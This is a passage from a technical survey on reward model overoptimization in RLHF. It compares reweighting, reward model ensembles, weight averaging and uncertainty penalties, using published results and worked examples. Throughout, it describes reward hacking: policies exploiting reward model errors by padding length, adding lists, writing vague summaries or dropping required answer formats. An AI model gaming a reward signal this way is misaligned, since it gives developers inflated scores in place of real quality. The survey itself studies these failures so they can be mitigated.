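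In their own method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 responses together every five steps, looks for patterns that the reward model seems to favor, and can add a penalty for a pattern it finds. A second model then applies the penalties to all new responses. After 200 steps, the score was 3.80 instead of 3.37 on the counseling benchmark and 60.5 instead of 54.8 on the story benchmark. Both scores were slightly below their peaks of 3.92 and 62.1.

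### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to keep the reward model current without new labels or full retraining. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. These change as the policy changes, even for the same text. A small added network combines them with the reward model's representation of the response. At each training step, R2M updates only this network and the reward model's final scoring layer.

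The experiments used RLOO and GRPO, two relatives of PPO that compare each response with others to the same prompt. For the chat task, the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had agreed with Claude least often in the tests by Luo, Cao and colleagues. These are the win rates with RLOO, adjusted for response length in the two chat columns:

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, chat | Qwen 2.5 3B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
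|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 22.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Fixed after extra training on labeled comparisons | 30.5% | 22.8% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

The reward model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out chat comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with Qwen's hidden states and to 78.6% with Llama's. Adding the hidden states without training the new parts lowered accuracy to 68.3% and 69.2%, respectively. But the held-out responses came from a fixed dataset, so these figures don't measure accuracy on the drifting policy's responses.

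R2M also creates its own training labels by treating the response with the highest reward score for each prompt as preferred to the one with the lowest. If the reward model wrongly favors stories about galactic empires, these labels will reinforce the error unless the hidden states happen to reveal it. A second part of the loss uses no preferences and pushes the scores within each group further apart. With only this part, the Llama policy still reached 31.5%, so about half of the improvement over the fixed reward model didn't depend on the preference labels.

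All these win rates were measured at the end of training. The training curves show that R2M led to higher reward scores and larger KL divergences, but they do not include a gold score. R2M may have delayed overoptimization, or it may have given the policy a more useful signal from the start.

### Costs, and which starting shifts each method can repair

Reweighting takes relatively little time. On eight A100 GPUs, Ackermann and colleagues' PPO run took 549 minutes, and the version with two retrainings took 653. Each retraining needed about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 to train the reward model. Fresh labels take much more time when they come from people. If a comparison takes three minutes, the 1,000 comparisons in one of Wolf and colleagues' rounds would take 50 hours of work.

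But old comparisons quickly become less useful as the policy moves away. By the same rough measure as before, Ackermann and colleagues' 278,496 comparisons would together be worth less than 1,000 fresh ones beyond a KL divergence of about 1.4 nats. Properly weighted old data therefore suit best-of-n with a moderate n, or very light reinforcement learning, better than a typical PPO run.

Reweighting can also correct a shift in the responses that exists when reinforcement learning starts, but only if the developer has the original comparisons and knows how likely each response was under the model that wrote it. Someone who downloads a finished reward model often has neither, and responses written by people have no such probabilities. The original responses must also include some like the current policy's, because reweighting cannot supply missing examples.

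A shift in the prompts is harder to correct with these weights. The formula for w assumes that each prompt is as common in training as in use, so the prompt probabilities cancel. A developer could estimate how common each kind of prompt has become and adjust the weights, but reweighting can't correct for prompts that never appeared in the comparisons. Fresh labels can cover new prompts, languages and tasks if the labelers can judge the answers.

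Neither method directly fixes a mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model did poorly under PPO, although their training data already included the policy's own responses. More such comparisons might have helped somewhat, but the better-supported remedy is to train a new reward model that starts from the policy or a later version of it.

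## Ensembles of reward models

Retraining requires either new labels or the probabilities of the old responses, but an ensemble requires neither. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and combines their scores, so a bad response gets the highest combined score only if more than one model overrates it.

### Agreement on familiar responses, disagreement on unfamiliar ones

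If the longer answer is also the more thorough one in every training comparison, a reward model that scores length fits the data as well as one that scores thoroughness, but the two score padded answers differently. Real reward models rarely differ this neatly, but many settings of the weights fit the same comparisons about equally well. Which one training reaches depends on the random seed, which determines the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Some developers also train each model on its own random sample of the comparisons.

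In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ when only their random seeds change. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different seed each time. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

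The differences between the reward models appeared under best-of-n. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks an average of 2.21 points higher than single samples. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored those picks only 1.96 points higher, and those from other pretraining runs 1.68 points higher. Two models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary out of 64 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run.

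When scored by models from other pretraining runs, the gain was about 76% as large at both n = 2 and n = 64. Regressional Goodhart predicts a constant ratio, so the disagreement up to n = 64 looks like ordinary noise. Reinforcement learning had a stronger effect. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the models came from different pretraining runs. Growing disagreement can therefore indicate that the policy is producing responses outside the reward models' training distribution.

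### Three ways to combine the scores

For an ensemble of k reward models with scores r₁ to r_k, the most common rules are:

- **Mean:** (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- **Minimum**, or worst-case optimization: the lowest of the k scores
- **Variance penalty**, or uncertainty-weighted optimization: mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average of (rᵢ − mean)² and λ sets the strength of the penalty

Here are five scores for each of two responses, with λ = 0.5:

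| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.69 |

The mean favors A because of one very high score. The minimum and the variance penalty favor B, as do four of the five reward models. But a single error can also change which response the minimum favors. If the fifth model gave B a score of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the minimum would favor A, while the variance penalty would still favor B by 1.37 to 0.

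The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that works for one ensemble may be far too strong for another. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtracted the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores.

The scores also need a common zero, which the training loss doesn't provide. If one model's scores for a prompt are all ten points too low, that model alone determines the minimum, although the mean still ranks the responses in the same order. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss to push the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

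### Ensembles with a matched policy

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules in a setup modeled on that of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The gold model labeled pairs of the policy's own responses to 46,000 instructions, so there was no distribution shift at the start. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble normally had five members, which differed only in their random seeds. Coste and colleagues also repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate.

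The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, the gold score did not decline whether the ensemble used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. With noisy labels, it eventually declined when the ensemble used the mean, but not with the other two rules. Ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

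Under PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 steps, with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to keep the gold score from declining during training, and a penalty that large lowered the score considerably. With noisy labels and a KL penalty of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable even when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps.

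These are full curves for both methods, but their KL values are not comparable. For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated the KL divergence as half the average squared log ratio between the two policies, which is accurate only when the policies are close.

Percentage changes in a score without a natural zero are hard to interpret, so win rates are a useful addition. The following figures show how often the ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's, with noisy labels:

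| Size of each reward model | Best-of-12,500, mean | Best-of-12,500, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, averaging the reward models' scores produced most of the improvement. Under PPO, penalizing variance among the scores added another 7 to 8 points, although the PPO results varied by about 3.5 points across reward models and runs. PPO can learn to produce whatever raises the mean score, including responses that only one reward model overrates, so the penalty has more of these responses to prevent than it does under best-of-n.

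Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The single reward models differed in robustness. Best-of-n did not overoptimize the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons, but it did overoptimize others with lower losses. The losses were close together, but this result still counts against the tentative link between loss and robustness that Gao and colleagues reported.

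Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement between ensemble members during PPO with noisy labels. The variance between members grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy among responses on which the members agreed, though agreement didn't make those responses correct. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a coherent answer, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

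### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tune ensemble, all members were fine-tuned from the same pretrained T5 model, just as Coste and colleagues fine-tuned all of theirs from the same Pythia model. In a pretrain ensemble, each member started from a separately pretrained T5 model. The gold score came from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same kind of data.

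Under best-of-64 with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summaries beat the base policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of a fine-tune ensemble and 90.0% with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. The rule for combining rewards mattered less than the type of ensemble. Within the pretrain ensemble, the minimum was the weakest rule, at 88.3%. With the smallest reward models, the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty were slightly better than the mean.

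PPO moved the policy much further and produced clear declines. The table shows gold scores with 220-million-parameter reward models, and both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores. Each figure comes from the end of a separate run, so together they form a coarse curve from strong to weak KL penalties.

| Task | KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
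| Dialogue | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Dialogue | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Dialogue | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Summaries | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Summaries | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Summaries | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With the pretrain ensemble, the gold score peaked at a weaker penalty and fell less as the penalty was weakened further. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the gold scores of both ensembles were still rising at the weakest penalty. But Eisenstein and colleagues found more cases of declining quality when the judge was PaLM-2-Large, a language model that had not seen the preference data. The T5 gold model had probably learned some of the same errors as the proxies.

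### Averaging weights instead of scores

Scoring a response with five reward models takes five times the computation of scoring it with one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' corresponding weights to create a single reward model. The individual models are all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but with variations in the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings.

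Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network, because the two can store the same feature in different places. Starting from the same pretrained model keeps their weights aligned. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two reward models trained this way produced a model whose accuracy was at least the average of the two models' accuracies, including on test data outside the training distribution.

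In Ramé and colleagues' summarization experiments, the gold score still rose and then fell during reinforcement learning, but averaging the weights of more reward models (up to ten) raised the peak and delayed the decline. A policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. They also argue that averaging weights handles wrong labels better than averaging scores does. Each model memorizes the wrong labels differently, so averaging the weights weakens what was memorized and keeps what the models have in common, while averaging the scores preserves the memorized errors.

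Weight averaging can't combine reward models from different pretraining runs, so it loses the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It also produces only one score, which leaves no disagreement between models to penalize or monitor.

Ensemble members can also share a network and have separate scoring layers, which saves computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that this works as well as a full ensemble. But the members' scores can then differ only because they weigh the same features differently. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable weights added throughout the network) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear scoring layers.

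*RewardUQ* (2026) tested both designs with newer models, along with uncertainty estimates from a single reward model. When the shared network was a frozen, general-purpose Qwen3 model, ensembles of scoring layers did worse than ensembles of LoRA adapters. The scoring-layer ensembles improved considerably when the shared network was a Skywork model already trained as a reward model. No method was best in every setting. The study scored methods higher for confident correct rankings and lower for confident wrong ones. It did not optimize a policy.

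### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After PPO with a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original posts also became about twice as long. When the reward models scored factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

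The word-count example, in which quality peaks at 300 words but the training answers stop at 200, shows how this can happen. With slightly noisy data, five reward models might learn to add 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 points per 100 words. The minimum of their scores rises by 2.8 points for every 100 words, without limit. For an answer of L hundred words, the variance-penalized score with λ = 0.5 is 3L − 0.01L², which keeps rising until the answer reaches 15,000 words. The members disagree more about longer answers, but not nearly enough to stop the optimization near 300 words.

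Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem mathematically. Suppose each member's score is the true quality plus a shared error c and an individual error u, all the errors are independent, and the individual errors have the same variance. With k members,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / k

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1) / k,

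where disagreement is the variance between the members' scores. Averaging reduces only the individual errors, and disagreement reflects only those errors. No other calculation from the scores can reveal the shared error either. If a response were one point worse than assumed and every member overrated it by one point more, all the scores would be exactly the same. Detecting the difference requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a correctness check.

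If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, k members reduce the error as much as k / (1 + (k−1)ρ) independent ones would. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four learned judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Their best-of-32 experiment suggests that the choice of rule matters little. A small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 math problems, and at least one solution was correct for about 37% of the problems. The mean of five judges selected a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and 10.8% for both the minimum and an uncertainty penalty. None of the differences from the mean was statistically significant. In a broader comparison, ensembles of five beat the average single judge by 2.8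 points. The base policy rarely solved a problem, so the experiment is a weak test of the differences between rules.

### Does disagreement track error?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had already found that disagreement between ensemble members was a poor guide to error. They trained ensembles on part of the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Another reward model, trained on the full dataset, supplied the labels and the true preference probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the error of the ensemble's combined prediction.

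The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. A correlation of 1 would mean that the members always disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. Gleave and Irving estimate that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Even this figure may be too high, because the test could not detect errors that the ensemble shared with the reward model that supplied the labels.

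Gleave and Irving also used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which comparisons to label. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more and formed better ensembles, which supports that suspicion.

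Ensemble variance can be useful for optimization even if it correlates only weakly with reward model error. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty only has to lower the reward of the most exploitable responses, and it can do that without ranking all errors correctly. This may be why ensembles helped in their experiments despite the earlier negative result.

Combining the best current models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, about twice the expected rate or more. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models judged which of two responses was better. On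 RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Leading models shared fewer errors with open-weight models than the models in either group shared with each other, but mixing the two groups did not always make the majority vote more accurate. Neither result involves optimizing a policy, but both suggest that using reward models from several companies does not guarantee independent errors.

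### What a starting shift might do

A starting shift could make an ensemble either more or less useful, depending on which errors it adds. Suppose that on familiar responses the shared error has a variance of 0.1 and each of five members has an individual error with a variance of 0.4. A shift then adds 0.4 to one of the two variances:

| | Error variance of one reward model | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
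|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Shift adds individual errors | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Shift adds shared errors | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Testing single reward models would show the same loss of reliability whether the new errors are specific to each model or shared by the whole ensemble. If they are specific to each model, averaging removes most of them and disagreement doubles, so the developer can see the problem. If they are shared, the error variance of the mean more than triples while disagreement stays the same. Shared errors are especially likely when all members learned from the same narrow data, as in the example with answer lengths. Low disagreement on unfamiliar prompts or responses is therefore not evidence that the scores are accurate.

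None of these ensemble studies deliberately varied the starting shift, though some included one. Gleave and Irving also measured disagreement on summaries of news articles, using reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts. *RewardUQ* trained reward models on datasets such as UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. Neither study optimized a policy.

Eisenstein and colleagues optimized policies in two tasks where the reward models faced a distribution shift from the start. In the dialogue task, the reward models were trained on responses from a 52-billion-parameter model and then scored responses from PaLM-2-XXS. Ensembles helped considerably, but the shift was probably mild, because the policy had already been trained on the preferred responses from the same dataset. In the news summarization task, the reward models were trained on a general dataset to judge whether one text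 follows from another, and then scored summaries during PPO. Ensembles helped only a little there, and pretrain ensembles were hardly better than fine-tune ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models gave high scores to the same simple strategy of writing short summaries. The two tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to the size of the shift.

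Their reward models also came from different pretraining runs than the policies. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, PPO did poorly when the reward model and policy had different base models, but here it brought large gains with both single reward models and ensembles. Without a reward model built from the policy itself for comparison, there is no way to tell how much the mismatch reduced these gains.

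*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three Qwen3 reward models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on a different resample of the data. Their scores serve as the proxy reward, and their disagreement indicates when a response is unfamiliar. The paper reports that policies with more conservative offline training, which is supposed to keep them close to a reference model, were more prone to reward hacking when later trained online.

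A direct test would be to train one ensemble on the policy's own responses and another on a different model's responses to the same prompts, with the same gold model labeling both sets, and then track gold scores and disagreement among members under best-of-n and PPO, using single reward models for comparison. If the ensemble trained on the other model's responses had a smaller advantage over single reward models but its members' disagreement stayed low, the added errors would be mostly shared, and more members of the same kind would not help.

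## Penalizing uncertain rewards

An ensemble measures uncertainty by comparing several reward models. A cheaper approach uses a single reward model and estimates how far each response lies from familiar data. The developer then replaces the reward score r with

r − λu,

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance penalty for ensembles has the same form, with the members' disagreement as u.

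### When a penalty protects the gold score

Suppose the reward model's error on every response is at most λu in either direction. The penalized score then never exceeds the gold score. If best-of-n picks response y over response y′, it follows that

gold score of y ≥ penalized score of y ≥ penalized score of y′ ≥ gold score of y′ − 2λu(y′).

The chosen response can therefore be worse than y′ by at most twice the penalty on y′. A huge reward error does no harm if u is large on the same response, but a huge error with a small u breaks the guarantee. (The energy score fails for this reason, since it falls as the reward score rises.)

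The guarantee has a price, as these three responses to one prompt illustrate. The last three columns give the penalized score for different values of λ:

| Response | Gold score | r | u | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Overrated | −1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Good but unusual | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

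With λ = 0.25 the overrated response still wins, and with λ = 0.5 the best response wins. Only λ = 1 satisfies the condition for the guarantee, and with that value the ordinary response wins. The reward model scored the best response correctly, but that response loses because unusual responses get a larger penalty.

### Caution: predicting the reward model's features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply such a penalty to best-of-n. Some reinforcement learning methods encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. Caution reverses this idea and penalizes bad predictions:

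1. The base policy writes responses to prompts from a training set. The main experiments used at most 5,000 examples from GSM8K.
2. The frozen reward model reads each prompt and response, and the program records the hidden features after its tenth layer.
3. A second, simpler network learns to predict those features from the same text.
4. For a new response, u is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. It should be small for typical responses and large for strange ones.
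5. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest r − λu, after rescaling r and u to have the same spread.

Training the predictor requires no preference labels or correct answers, and computing u costs about as much as computing r.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was an OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, like the one in LeVine and colleagues' translation tests. The gold score was the share of correct answers. Yu, Wu and Block traced full curves up to n = 512, a nominal KL divergence of 5.2 nats. The table shows the peak of each curve and its value at n = 512:

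| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward plus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. Yu, Wu and Block also cite a 15.5% improvement, but this compares the penalized method's peak with the unpenalized method's end point. They say that accuracy on GSM8K rises steadily with n under the penalty, although the table includes a 1.5-point decline.

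The paper calls GSM8K "in domain", MATH-500 "out of distribution" and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, "out of domain" relative to the predictor, which learned only from GSM8K. OpenAssistant had trained the reward model separately on other data, so there was probably a starting shift on all three benchmarks. The steeper fall on BigBench-Hard therefore does not measure the effect of a larger starting shift. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and answer format.

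On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, using the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward score. At n = 512, including the reward score lowered performance by 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 11.1 on BigBench-Hard. The reward score had evidently become harmful there, so a developer would have done better to ignore it and pick the most typical response.

The format of the answers may be part of the explanation. The policy was prompted to end with four hash signs and a number. For a problem about laundry, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses was a long solution that omitted this line and gave an answer of 50 pounds instead of 100. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th place to first. Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice, so even guessing would score far above 1.7%, which suggests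 that the reward model was selecting responses without an answer that the grader could read. A simple format check might have prevented much of the decline, but the comparisons don't include one. They also omit majority voting, which, like the penalty, favors typical answers but needs no reward model.

Accuracy depended on which features the predictor learned to imitate. When it imitated a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 on GSM8K was at most 74.9%. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of the simplified ones, but ended at 78.4% to 80.2% accuracy instead of 81.3% to 82.2%. A predictor that is too accurate is no better at detecting strange responses, because it also predicts their features and so makes them look familiar.

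Yu, Wu and Block also prove a theorem for a simplified model in which responses are normally distributed vectors and the true reward depends on only some of their components. The learned reward scores those components correctly but also depends on irrelevant ones. If the relevant and irrelevant parts of the score have equal variance, best-of-n achieves 71% of the best possible gold score at every n. With a penalty on the irrelevant components, the shortfall stays below a constant while the best possible score keeps growing with n, so the percentage achieved approaches 100%. But the gold score never falls in this model, even without the penalty, so the theorem applies to selection on noise and doesn't explain the declines in the experiments.

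The theorem also assumes that the predictor learns from the region where the reward model is right. In the experiments, the predictor learned from the base policy's responses, which Yu, Wu and Block use as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. This substitution may fail if those responses already differ from the training data when optimization starts.

### Bayesian reward models

An ensemble samples a few of the many weight settings that fit the comparisons. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) instead approximated the distribution of plausible weights around one trained model. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and then applied the Laplace approximation. This treats the plausible adapter weights as normally distributed around the trained ones, with a covariance matrix Σ that has larger variance in directions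 where changing the weights barely affects the fit.

The variance of a response's score is then

Λ(x, y) = gᵀ Σ g,

where g measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each adapter weight. A response has a high variance if its score depends on weights that the comparisons did not pin down. The penalized score is r − k√Λ or r − kΛ, with k in the role of λ.

The experiment followed the best-of-n design of Coste and colleagues but used a 70-million-parameter proxy. It again had no starting shift and included full curves up to n = 12,500. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually declined, and both penalties reduced overoptimization. An ensemble also did much better than the ordinary reward model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at small KL divergences. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method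 also helps under RLHF, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

A Bayesian penalty assumes that some setting of the reward model's weights is right and measures how much uncertainty the comparisons leave about which one. Liu and colleagues view reward hacking as a problem of model misspecification, in which no setting is right. In the word-count example, reward models trained on short answers agreed so closely that a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 let answers grow to 15,000 words. The penalty would have to be 50 times as strong to stop them at 300 words, where quality peaks. Subtracting one standard deviation would never stop them, because it only lowers the gain from 3 to 2.86 points per 100 words. Ten times as many comparisons of short answers would cut the variance to a tenth without reducing the reward model's error on long answers, so the variance penalty would have to be 500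 times as strong instead of 50.

### Penalties inside PPO

Under PPO, the penalty becomes part of what the policy learns from. The main study of this is *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues. Their measure requires only the reward model's last layer, which represents a response as a list of features e and multiplies them by a set of scoring weights. It is

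u = b·√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = cI + the sum of e·eᵀ over the training responses,

where b and c are constants and I is the identity matrix. M records how often each combination of features appeared in training. With two features, c = 1 and 9,999 training responses that all have features (1, 0), a new response with the same features has u = 0.01b. One with features (0, 1) has u = b, a hundred times as much. The theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves out an additional constant error.

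M counts single responses, but a reward model learns from the differences between the two responses in each pair. If both responses in every pair had the same length, length would count as familiar under M even though the comparisons contained no evidence about whether longer is better. The Bayesian scoring layer in *RewardUQ* avoids this by using the difference between the two responses' features. This layer achieved the best results in most of the study's settings, but not when the training data was UltraFeedback.

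The simplest way to use u is to subtract it from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst scoring weights separately for each response. Their method, AdvPO, looks for one set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. It trains the policy to maximize

the minimum over plausible weights of [average score of the policy's responses − average score of reference responses] − β·KL.

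The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, such as good ones from the dataset. If g is the policy's average features minus the references', the worst case lowers the bracketed difference by b·√(gᵀ M⁻¹ g). Suppose half of the policy's responses deviate from the references by +1 in an unfamiliar direction and half by −1. A per-response penalty would apply to all of them, but AdvPO subtracts nothing because g is zero. No single change to the scoring weights could overrate both halves, but the reward model could still overrate both if the features themselves are misleading.

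Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter proxy, a 13-billion-parameter gold model and no KL penalty. The training pairs came from the datasets rather than the policy, so the policy's outputs differed from the training data from the start, but the researchers did not vary the size of this shift. They tracked results throughout 1,500 training steps. Under ordinary PPO, u generally rose as the gold score fell. Under AdvPO, the gold score stayed high, u stayed stable and the policy remained closer to its starting point. AdvPO penalizes u, which partly explains why u stayed stable.

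In a second experiment, the reward model learned from human preferences, and GPT-4 compared the final policies' responses, with people deciding the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The table shows wins, ties and losses for the method named first:

| Comparison | Dialogue (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs. PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0% | 50 / 20 / 30% |
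| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0% | 75 / 7 / 18% |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0% | 55 / 6 / 39% |
| AdvPO vs. penalty on each response | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5% | 67 / 3 / 30% |

The simple penalty beat PPO on dialogue by 67 wins to 54, a difference that could easily be chance. AdvPO's lead over PPO on summaries falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses the reference responses, so good references account for much of the gain.

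Miao, Ding and colleagues changed the reward model as well as the penalty. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a few features, keeping what predicts the preference and discarding the rest. PPO then maximizes

r − γ·√((s − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where s is the compressed version of the response, and μ and S are the mean and covariance of s for the initial policy's responses. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, counts a deviation as large if the initial policy rarely varies in that direction.

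With Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 as the judge, adding the penalty won 28% of comparisons and lost 24% on helpfulness prompts, and won 39% and lost 16% on harmlessness prompts. The new reward model made a bigger difference. Even without the penalty, it beat the standard one by 59% to 14% on helpfulness and 64% to 8% on harmlessness. These comparisons were made at the end of training, so they don't show whether or when gold scores declined.

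Miao and colleagues report that exploitative responses are outliers in InfoRM's compressed features but not in the features of standard reward models. Their penalty may therefore be of little use with a downloaded reward model. Zhang and colleagues found a useful signal in the last layer of an ordinary reward model, but they measured distance from the preference data, not from the initial policy's responses.

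Two methods from 2026 reduce the influence of uncertain rewards instead of subtracting a penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets error margins that hold at a chosen rate on held-out data, to adjust how strongly each response affects a GRPO update. It reports less reward hacking on three datasets. However, the guarantee of conformal prediction normally requires new data to resemble the held-out data, and optimization changes the responses being scored. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts a reward when either the reward model or the human preferences are uncertain. If the discount multiplies the score, its effect depends on where zero lies, because halving a score of −4 raises it to −2 and makes the response more attractive.

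### What the penalties detect after a starting shift

These methods all measure unfamiliarity, but relative to different things:

| Method | What counts as familiar | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | The base policy's typical responses | Best-of-n |
| Laplace approximation | Responses whose scores the comparisons determine well | Best-of-n |
| AdvPO | The reward model's training responses | PPO |
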